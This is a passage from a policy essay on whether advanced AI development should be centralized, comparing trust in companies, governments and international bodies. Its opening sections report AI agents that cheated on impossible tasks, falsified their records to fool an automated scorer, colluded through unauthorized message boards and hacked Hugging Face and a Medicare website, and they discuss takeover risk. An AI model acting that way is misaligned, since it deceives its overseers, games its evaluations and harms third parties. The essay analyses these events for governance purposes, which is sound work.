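This supports Finnveden's concern that AI systems might cooperate against people's wishes. But the agents were far from independent, since about 95% were copies of one internal OpenAI model and most of the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. If their choices were as closely correlated as the errors of the identical forecasters, 1,200 agents would provide only as much evidence as about 1.5 independent cases. Other companies' agents have also set up unauthorized message boards, according to Wijk and colleagues, but nobody has shown that models from competing companies would cooperate on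 this scale.

The test itself may also explain some of the behavior. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, and impossible tasks gave them an unusual reason to cheat. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. They caught several of its errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

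Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company, compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. She expects that by early 2027 AI agents will probably be able to run hidden copies of themselves that the company doesn't control.

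A commenter on her post suggested more simply that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks. The evidence partly supports this. The agents that explained why they wanted to falsify their own records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The attack also faded after many agents' runs ended and the others found little that would help them cheat. Even so, agents with these narrow goals broke into another company's systems, and if they had had a goal that lasted beyond the test, they could have hidden and continued the attack.

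Decentralizers can point out that merging the AI companies would make more of the world depend on copies of the same model. They can also note that Hugging Face, an independent company, cut off the remaining agents' access to its systems on July 13. Centralizers can reply that relying on an outside victim to stop an attack after several days is poor protection against a more capable system.

### The arguments over a single Western project

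Before the Hugging Face incident, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote Forethought's paper on merging Western AI projects, which they described as a rough research note. They expected a merger to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and governments can regulate several companies without merging them. Competition may also lead companies to publish safety research to look responsible, or to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The critics who made the urn argument had seen little sign of such a race to the top on safety by late 2024.

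The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Merging American projects might not produce the longer lead that supporters hope for, because the merged project might be more bureaucratic and less innovative, and China might respond by merging its own projects. China might even try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even a longer lead would help only if the United States used it to slow down. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause at the crucial moment.

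A single project would give thieves fewer targets and have more money for security. But if it were much larger than the separate companies combined, it could have more buildings and employees to secure. Forethought concludes that merging the projects would probably do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

One critic used invented numbers to illustrate how having more projects could make a theft more likely. In the example, a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, the thief might have to divide its efforts and have only a 33% chance against each, but the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.67^3, or 70%. This objection is good if the companies protect themselves separately, with different levels of care, but weaker if the government requires all of them to meet the same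 high standard, as Davidson and Hadshar think it could.

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. They had seen no convincing plan to stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became powerful enough. They also thought that how well projects were run mattered more than how many there were.

They don't accept that a merger is inevitable. As training becomes more expensive, some companies may drop out, but others can survive if the market is large enough. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the revenue and still make money. Governments could also keep the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it offer others cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Or they could make it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective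 computing power as its best one.

The most important objection concerns Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of misalignment risk, which was below 10%. Suppose a merger cut the risk of an AI takeover by one-fifth but added a 3% chance of permanent dictatorship if people kept control of AI. If the takeover risk started at 10%, the merger would raise the combined risk of the two disasters to about 11%, so it would be a mistake. If the takeover risk started at 50%, the merger would lower the combined risk to about 42%. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledged that the risks from takeover or the spread of extremely dangerous technology might outweigh the risk from concentrated power, and that they had not modeled the trade-off.

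But the same calculation can favor keeping the projects separate. If the starting risk were 50% and a merger raised the takeover risk by one-fifth because of China's response, the combined risk would rise to about 61%. A higher estimate of misalignment risk makes it more important to know how a merger would affect the risk, but doesn't determine whether the merger would help.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as centralizing. The critics think control would already be centralized if regulators decided who could train which models and how. Davidson and Hadshar use the word only for a single project that does all the main training, because such a project would give one group exclusive control of the technology. Someone who fears misalignment could accept their conclusion and still support a strong regulator with power over every company.

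Another critic argued for comparing projects at the same level of AI capability, not on the same date. A merged project that pooled everyone's chips might reach dangerous capabilities years earlier, leaving less time for alignment research. This is a serious problem for anyone who supports a merger mainly because of misalignment, unless the project could be trusted to use its lead to work on safety.

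### Alignment findings that would move each side

Centralizers should be more willing to accept several projects if a weaker AI that people trust could reliably catch a stronger one misbehaving, because one aligned AI might then protect people even if others overtook it. They should also be more willing if one company found an alignment method that others could adopt with little effort or delay, because careful projects would no longer fall behind.

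If models from competing companies cooperated against their instructions in controlled tests, decentralizers should want tighter limits on every developer. Researchers could give the models opposing assignments and see whether they still helped each other, and whether any of them reported the others when offered a credible reward. Strong evidence that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power should also make decentralizers favor tighter limits, but it would be a poor argument for a single project that planned to use the same training.

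The cause of the Hugging Face incident also matters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs produced such behavior and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. If OpenAI's training in collaboration was responsible, other companies may be able to avoid the problem. If the behavior came from methods that every company uses, decentralizers should be less confident that a rival's AI would behave better.

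Researchers could measure shared failures more directly by giving many companies' models the same opportunities to cheat or deceive, then comparing which ones misbehave and when. They would need to vary the difficulty of the tests, for the reason Jo gives, because a test on which almost every model misbehaves would make them all look alike. Low correlations between the models' failures would strengthen the case for several projects among people who think one sound system is enough to prevent a catastrophe, but would make several projects look more dangerous to people who think one bad system is enough to cause one.

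If alignment turned out to be easy, centralizers would lose one of their main reasons for wanting fewer developers, though they could still worry about many people misusing AI. Decentralizers would have more reason to worry about coups by the people the AI obeyed.

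## Whether governments, companies or international bodies deserve more trust

If AI systems obey people, much depends on which people they obey. Control of advanced AI could rest mainly with the companies that build it, with national governments, or with international bodies that governments create together. People have good reasons to doubt all three, so it is useful to compare them.

### How the candidates compare

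Someone choosing an institution to oversee advanced AI would want to know whether it understands the technology, whether it gains from being careful, whether the people it affects can hold it to account, and whether people can leave if it behaves badly. They would also want to know whether an interest group could capture it, meaning get it to serve the group instead of the public.

| Criterion | Companies | Governments | International bodies |
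|---|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Highest, since they build the models and see them first | Uneven: Britain's AISI runs demanding tests, while the US government's testing center has a small budget and no permanent leader | Little so far for AI; they would have to borrow members' experts |
| Incentives | Profit and fear of falling behind, with some pressure from customers | Votes and national security, but also advantage over rivals | Keeping members on board, which discourages confronting the strongest |
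| Accountability to those affected | Mostly to shareholders, and to courts after harm occurs | To voters and courts at home, but hardly to foreigners | To member governments, and only indirectly to citizens |
| Resistance to capture | Weak against founders and large investors | Varies; lobbyists and advisers often have business interests | Strong against a single company, weak against a powerful member |
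| Whether people can leave | Customers can, bystanders can't | Moving abroad is hard, but voters can change the leadership | Governments can often withdraw, individuals can't |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given one of the best reasons to trust companies, though he also wants Congress to regulate them. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, he said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand, and argued that today's best AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A developer is well placed to judge reliability, and a private one is free to refuse, whereas nobody outside the government could have refused if the army had built the AI itself.

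Forethought makes the strongest case against trusting companies in its note on AGI and world government. It points out that nobody designed corporate rules for political power. Competition also protects customers more than other people. Someone who distrusts OpenAI can stop using ChatGPT, but Australians did not consent to an OpenAI agent breaking into a Medicare website.

Forethought's argument is also a defense of governments, which at least have constitutions, courts and elections meant to restrain powerful people. Buterin, their toughest critic in this debate, thinks the danger often comes from the center. The economist George Stigler raised a different worry in 1971, arguing that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Elections also don't help foreigners. A Kenyan hospital may depend on an American model, but Kenyans can't vote in American elections.

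The best defense of international bodies comes from Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who propose a treaty under which the United States and China would monitor each other, so neither would have to trust the other's good intentions. The classic objection is Immanuel Kant's warning in 1795 that a single world state would become a soulless despotism. Its subjects would have nowhere else to go. Real international bodies are far less powerful than that, and most of their critics complain that they are too weak. But a body strong enough to stop a superpower might also be strong enough to justify Kant's fear.

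People who fear tyranny value the ability to leave a governance system, but people who fear a single reckless developer see it as a loophole. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a country withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Whom the public trusts

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compared trust in different governments. Interviewers asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Respondents could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much", "none at all" or "not sure". Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans that March.

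| Share with a lot of trust or some trust in | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

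In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), most people trust their own government more than a foreign superpower, but there are exceptions. Nigerians trust the United States, China and the EU much more than Nigeria, and Greeks also trust all three more than Greece. The EU is the closest thing in the survey to an international body. A median of 48% trust it in non-member countries, nearly as many as the 54% in member countries. A project that the United States or China ran alone would start with much less public trust.

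These answers partly reflect people's political loyalties and feelings about AI, not only their judgment of regulatory skill. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party trusted their country's regulation more than the party's opponents did. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI also had more trust than people who were mainly concerned.

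Party loyalty can quickly change how much Americans trust their government to regulate AI. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center (2026). By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Little had changed in the institutions themselves that would explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions. People who favor a national project because they like the current president may not want the next one to inherit it.

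Companies are no more trusted. In the same February survey, 59% of the 5,119 adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, unchanged from 2024, according to The Next Web. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When a consulting firm asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight large technology companies they most trusted to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure, and Google came first with 10%, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026).

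Many voters want more AI regulation even though they distrust Congress to provide it. Quinnipiac found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Veleonis reported that 58% of voters wanted more federal regulation, while 83% distrusted Congress to do it responsibly, so some voters must hold both views. These views can be consistent, since someone can think a poor regulator is better than none. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people want companies and the government to share responsibility for managing AI.

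People outside the United States also tend to favor regulation. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, according to The New Times, and 46% were willing to trust AI systems.

Small differences in the survey results shouldn't carry much weight, because results vary from one survey to another. dev.ua reports that Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts Americans' trust in their own government to regulate AI at 31%, the lowest of any country it lists. In Pew's survey the American figure was 44%, twice the Greek figure. Both international surveys also predate the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. More importantly, surveys measure an institution's reputation, which can show whether the public would accept it as a steward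 of AI but not how well it would behave in that role.

### What companies have done

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its own safety rules. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

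The change is defensible because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a reckless one. But the pledge mattered most in that situation, when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. If a company can delete a rule when following it would hurt the company, outsiders can learn about its current intentions from the rule but little about what it will do later. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is better evidence of caution than the old pledge was, because the company made an actual sacrifice, but nobody outside could have required it.

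OpenAI's handling of the Medicare break-in is a clearer failure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics website and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI didn't tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.

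OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This helps OpenAI's case a little, because a company determined to hide the incident could have kept quiet. But it also shows how much Australia depended on the company's willingness to report itself.

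OpenAI behaved better once the delay became public. It told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, and said it would support mandatory reporting. Australia's prime minister had revealed the earlier break-ins in late September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The change suggests that the company needed outside pressure to report hacks promptly.

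The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia didn't open the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. While the agency was investigating, its security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The public knows this because a senator asked for the documents and the government had to table them. Parliaments can't get a foreign company's internal messages as easily.

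A legal deadline may not be enough to fix slow reporting. Services Australia took 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches between mid-2018 and mid-2025, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Unlike the Medicare break-in, most of those cases put people's personal information at risk. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* adds that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time. OpenAI failed to warn the agency, but it was faster by this measure, waiting about four weeks after recording its incident.

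### What governments have done

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a revealing test of a government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Two months later, the department insisted that Anthropic's Claude models be available for "all lawful uses". In its court petition, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

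Talks collapsed, and in March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally uses for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. But the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This continued use is hard to reconcile with a belief that the models were too dangerous to rely on.

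The department had issued its label under two laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law, finding that the department had violated the First Amendment because it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

The court's majority in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic replied in its petition that this reading would let a law aimed at hostile foreigners cover any government contractor.

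On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court still hadn't decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the same day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, because the department's suppliers build weapons and Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build them.

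Decentralizers can cite this as evidence that officials will punish a company that refuses them. Centralizers can answer that voters elected the government, not Amodei, so he should not decide what an army may do. Both points are fair, but they leave out Congress, which could write the limits into law and apply them to every supplier. Without such a law, one company's refusal protects the public only until another company accepts the work. "All lawful uses" is also a weak limit on surveillance if existing law relies on the government having too few people to watch everyone.

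Governments also risk being captured by industry. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, who controls an AI developer, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the panel breaks rules on open meetings and balanced membership. A judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She has not ruled on whether the panel broke the law, and its organizers say that members gain no advantage in winning contracts.

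### The military exemption

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. These powers give a public body leverage over companies on behalf of people who are not their customers.

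The EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also excludes national defense. Decentralizers find these exemptions alarming because the most plausible ways to stage a coup involve soldiers and security services. A strict regulator with power over every company but not the army might even make a coup easier, since it would weaken companies that might resist and leave the army's AI unrestricted.

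Governments have reasons for exempting military AI. EU treaties leave national security to member states, and publishing how a weapon works could help an enemy defeat it. Neither reason rules out oversight, because legislators and inspectors with security clearances could examine military AI in secret, as some legislatures already do with intelligence agencies. The exemption is therefore a better reason to add a separate military watchdog than to give up on civilian regulation. It is also a strong argument against trusting a government with sole control of AI just because it regulates companies well.

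### What inspectors and vetoes can do

People who want an international body for AI usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model. Its record shows that competent inspectors can find violations and still fail to stop them.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared but missed a secret nuclear weapons program, parts of which were at a complex they were visiting. The agency responded with a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice, although each country decides whether to accept it. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where their laboratory tests showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea then refused them access to two suspicious sites. The IAEA reported the refusal to the UN Security Council, but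 North Korea still went on to build nuclear weapons.

In March 2003, the director of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program in Iraq. He was right, but the United States invaded within two weeks. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with inspectors.

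The IAEA's technical work has often been good, particularly since the reforms of the 1990s, but other governments decide how to respond to its findings. An AI inspectorate would face a harder task because the most important data centers would be in the United States and China. Most of the IAEA's experience is with weaker states, since the countries that the nuclear treaty recognizes as nuclear powers let it inspect only what they offer.

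Enforcement would be subject to veto in the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block a resolution to protect themselves or an ally. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. In March 2024, it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed a month later.

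In 1946, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear work, in which no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to outvote it. The veto survives because powerful countries won't join a body that can act against them. The United States or China might refuse to join an AI body without vetoes, but if they had vetoes, the body couldn't punish either of them.

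### Why distrust doesn't settle the question

A person who distrusts companies, governments and international bodies could support either side. They might want AI spread widely so that nobody has much power, or put under joint control so that each institution can block the others.

Suppose a government, a company and an international body each have a 10% chance of wanting to abuse a powerful AI system, and each decides independently. If any one of them could abuse it alone, the chance that at least one would try is 27%. If all three had to agree, the chance would be 0.1%. But requiring agreement would also make it harder to act in an emergency. If each would approve a necessary step 90% of the time, all three would approve it only 73% of the time.

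These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the institutions decide independently. A government can threaten a company with blacklisting, and its diplomats vote in international bodies. Joint control offers much less protection if one government can pressure the company and the international body to go along with it.

The better choice depends on which danger a person has in mind. Mutual blocking works well against a seizure of power because it stops anyone from acting alone. It doesn't stop a criminal with a downloaded model, and it could be fatal if a misaligned system spread while the three were still arguing. Dispersal avoids the deadlock but relies on defenders keeping up with attackers. Respondents to Buterin's polls chose another response to distrust, preferring a ten-year delay to any monopoly.

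Someone who trusts nobody to govern AI may still think an elected government is slightly less dangerous than a company. If somebody has to be in charge, that slight difference is enough reason for them to choose the government.

### Conduct that would be evidence of trustworthiness

Good conduct is evidence of trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy institution would probably have acted differently. Suppose an observer thinks a company has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. Almost every large developer publishes a safety policy. If 95% of trustworthy companies and 90% of untrustworthy ones would do so, a published policy should raise the observer's estimate only to 51%. If 80% of trustworthy companies but only 20% of untrustworthy ones would promptly report a break-in that nobody else had noticed, such a report should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

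A company would give the strongest evidence that it deserves trust by keeping a limit that hurt its business while a rival ignored it, or by giving outsiders the power to enforce the limit. Quickly reporting incidents that outsiders would have missed would also be strong evidence, as would letting auditors publish damaging findings. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is weak evidence until one of them gives up something substantial to keep it.

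A government would earn more trust by obeying court rulings against it, letting independent inspectors examine its military AI, enforcing the same rules on its favorite suppliers as on its critics, and reporting its own failures on time. In the Anthropic dispute, an important test will be whether the Pentagon complies if the full appeals court rules against it.

No international body has yet sent inspectors into a data center in one of the two leading AI countries, found a violation that the country wanted to hide, and published it. This would be the most important test of an international body's power over AI. If the country then stopped the work, centralizers would have evidence that an international authority can restrain a superpower. If it expelled the inspectors and carried on, decentralizers could reasonably say that the inspection treaty had bound only the countries too weak to ignore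 it.

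## Which disagreements are about facts and which about values

Proof that inspectors could restrain a superpower would win over some of the decentralizers who expect a central authority to fail or become abusive. It would not persuade those who think nobody should hold that much power, however well they use it, because their objection is about values.

### The same-probabilities test

The two sides disagree only about facts, including forecasts, if they would choose the same policy once they agreed on the probability of every outcome. If they would still choose different policies, their disagreement is at least partly about values.

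The figures below are invented, but assume that everyone accepts them.

| | Chance of extinction | Chance of permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| AI decentralized | 10% | 2% |
| AI centralized | 6% | 8% |

Centralizing lowers the chance of extinction by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of dictatorship by 6. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with extinction. If extinction counts as 1 unit of harm and dictatorship as w units, the expected harm is:

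Decentralized: 0.10 + 0.02w

Centralized: 0.06 + 0.08w

Centralizing does less harm only if 0.06w is less than 0.04, or w is below two-thirds. Someone who thinks dictatorship is half as bad as extinction gets an expected harm of 0.11 for decentralizing and 0.10 for centralizing, and should favor centralizing. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad gets 0.12 and 0.14, and should favor decentralizing. They agree completely about what AI will do, so no experiment on AI could resolve their disagreement.

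People often hide this trade-off by giving a single number, P(doom), for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can include extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilization. If it includes permanent dictatorship, P(doom) in the example is 12% with decentralized AI and 14% with centralized AI. If it includes only extinction, the figures are 10% and 6%, so centralizing looks safer. Anyone who picks the plan with the lower P(doom) has set w at 1 or 0, perhaps without noticing.

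### Five questions about values

The example depends on how bad a lasting dictatorship would be. People living under one could still have friends and families, which is a reason to put w well below 1. But a regime that tortured people for generations might be worse than extinction. Caring about future generations doesn't settle the matter, because extinction would prevent them from existing and a permanent dictatorship would rule over them.

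People also disagree about whether consent matters apart from outcomes. At a w of 0.5, centralizing is slightly better, but a pluralist might still reject it because nobody agreed to be ruled by the project. Adding up harms accounts for that objection only if ruling people without their consent counts as a harm in itself.

Respondents to Buterin's 2023 polls preferred a ten-year delay in AI to a monopoly over it in all nine comparisons, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body. The margin was at least two to one in seven of them, so respondents seem to feel strongly about avoiding a monopoly. But Nielsen points out a large selection effect, since Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currencies and would naturally oppose central control.

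Even a representative sample wouldn't show why respondents chose delay. They might expect a monopolist to abuse its power, which is a forecast, or believe that nobody is entitled to a monopoly, which is a value. The polls also didn't offer the option to let many developers continue without a delay, so they are better evidence that these respondents distrusted monopolies than that they wanted AI spread widely.

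Another question is who may impose risk on whom. A hypothetical AI project might cut the risk of death from 10% to 4% for a billion people in its member countries but raise it from 10% to 12% for a billion people elsewhere. The average risk would fall from 10% to 8%. Someone who cares only about total risk would approve, but someone who thinks a government may not endanger foreigners to protect its own citizens would not. Decentralizers face the same problem, because a developer who publishes a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who did not agree to it.

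Both sides also have to weigh the benefits that restrictions would delay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much a planner would pay to eliminate the risk. As a rough illustration of the tradeoff, if AI could prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths each year, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, that threshold would rise to 3.7 points. How many deaths AI could prevent is a question of fact, but whether to count people not yet born is a question of values. Counting them would justify a long delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

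Finally, people disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Some centralizers think developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, while many decentralizers think governments should have to show that it is dangerous before restricting it. This matters most when there is little evidence, as with AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says there is no standard method for estimating P(doom) and no historical data to base it on. Decentralizers can likewise ask a central authority to prove, before it takes power, that others could remove it.

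### Values that look like facts, and facts that look like values

In public debate, a factual claim often sounds more objective than a moral one. A person who thinks a government has no right to control AI may therefore argue that it would never work. One can check by asking whether they would accept the control if it worked. If they wouldn't, evidence about enforcement will not change their mind.

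A disagreement that seems to be about values can also be about facts. One person may say dictatorship would be worse than extinction, and another that it would be far better. But the first may be picturing camps and torture, and the second a dull one-party state that most people could ignore. They may also disagree about how long the regime would last. These are differences in forecasts, even though they affect the value each person gives w. The same-probabilities test works only if both people are imagining an equally cruel regime that lasts equally long.

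Motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they would like to be true, can also turn a preference into a factual claim. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and asked how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who wanted to build AGI soon averaged 3.4, compared with 1.8 for those who thought nobody should ever build it. This correlation doesn't establish whether people who trust the off switch see less reason to wait, which would be sensible, or people who are eager for AGI like to think the switch will work.

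Field's survey suggests another explanation, that some experts hadn't encountered the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on, so it bears directly on whether people could turn them off. The least worried experts knew least about such ideas. Explaining them might change some minds, though worried people also have more reason to read about them.

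The experts disagreed less about whether catastrophic risks deserve concern than about whether people overstate them. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks and only 17% thought safety work often wastes time, 43% agreed that people overstate the risks. This is consistent with a mainly factual dispute, but Field didn't ask the experts how they would weigh extinction against dictatorship. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and at most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

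Values can also influence the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that someone uses to judge a new one. The computer scientist Yann LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe over decades of small improvements. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says that publishing advanced AI is like handing out nuclear weapons. Someone who accepts either comparison has almost settled on a policy. Buterin instead cites the fear of overpopulation, which he says inspired China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India.

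Nielsen's own examples suggest a better way to choose a comparison. He grew up expecting acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer to cause terrible suffering, but people responded more strongly as each threat grew. He doubts that this would work for what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that are easy to make and could destroy civilization. It is a factual question whether AI leaves people time to respond after the first serious failure. If people agreed on the answer, they would have much less room to pick whichever comparison suited them.

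### Where the arguments first diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, the largest study of these arguments, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) analyzed 463 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show. Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third combined their results. The models also added premises that the argument needed but the guest had not stated.

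Truong and colleagues then paired optimists about existential risk with pessimists and used the models to find where each pair's arguments first conflicted. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments, for example, first conflicted over whether people can control advanced AI by designing it well. The models sorted these points of conflict into five types. A September 2026 revision of the study used many more pairs and got a noticeably different result for values.

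| Type of premise where the arguments first diverge | Original version (1,072 pairs) | Revised version (7,477 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 37% | 40% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 27% | 26% |
| Factual: what is or was true | 19% | 19% |
| Definitional: what a word means | 17% | About 4% |
| Value: what is good or bad | 1% | 11% |

In both versions, more than 80% of the divergences are about causes, forecasts or facts. The share about values rose from 1% to 11%, so it depends heavily on the method and sample, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much of the AI debate is about values.

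The method may also miss value disagreements. In the original version, guests left more than 90% of their moral premises unsaid. Truong and colleagues take this as a sign that the guests thought them obvious. The premises that the models supplied for Yampolskiy were obvious, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad. But two people can agree that extinction and dictatorship are bad but disagree about which is worse, and a guest who never has to choose between them may not reveal which they think is worse.

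The main causal dispute was about autonomous AI. Some optimists argued that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, so AI that people design would not have it. Pessimists replied that an AI pursuing almost any goal could seek resources and try to preserve itself in order to achieve that goal. The two sides had more in common on misuse. Eight guests on the optimistic side thought the danger came from people misusing AI rather than from AI acting on its own, while pessimists tended to see misuse as an additional danger.

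Seven guests worried that a few organizations or states would use AI to control everyone else, and three worried that AI would help malicious people cause a catastrophe. The study classed both concerns as pessimistic and compared only optimists with pessimists, so it never compared guests who feared concentrated power with guests who feared widespread misuse. That comparison matters most for the question of centralizing. The study is therefore more informative about whether AI is dangerous than about who should control it.

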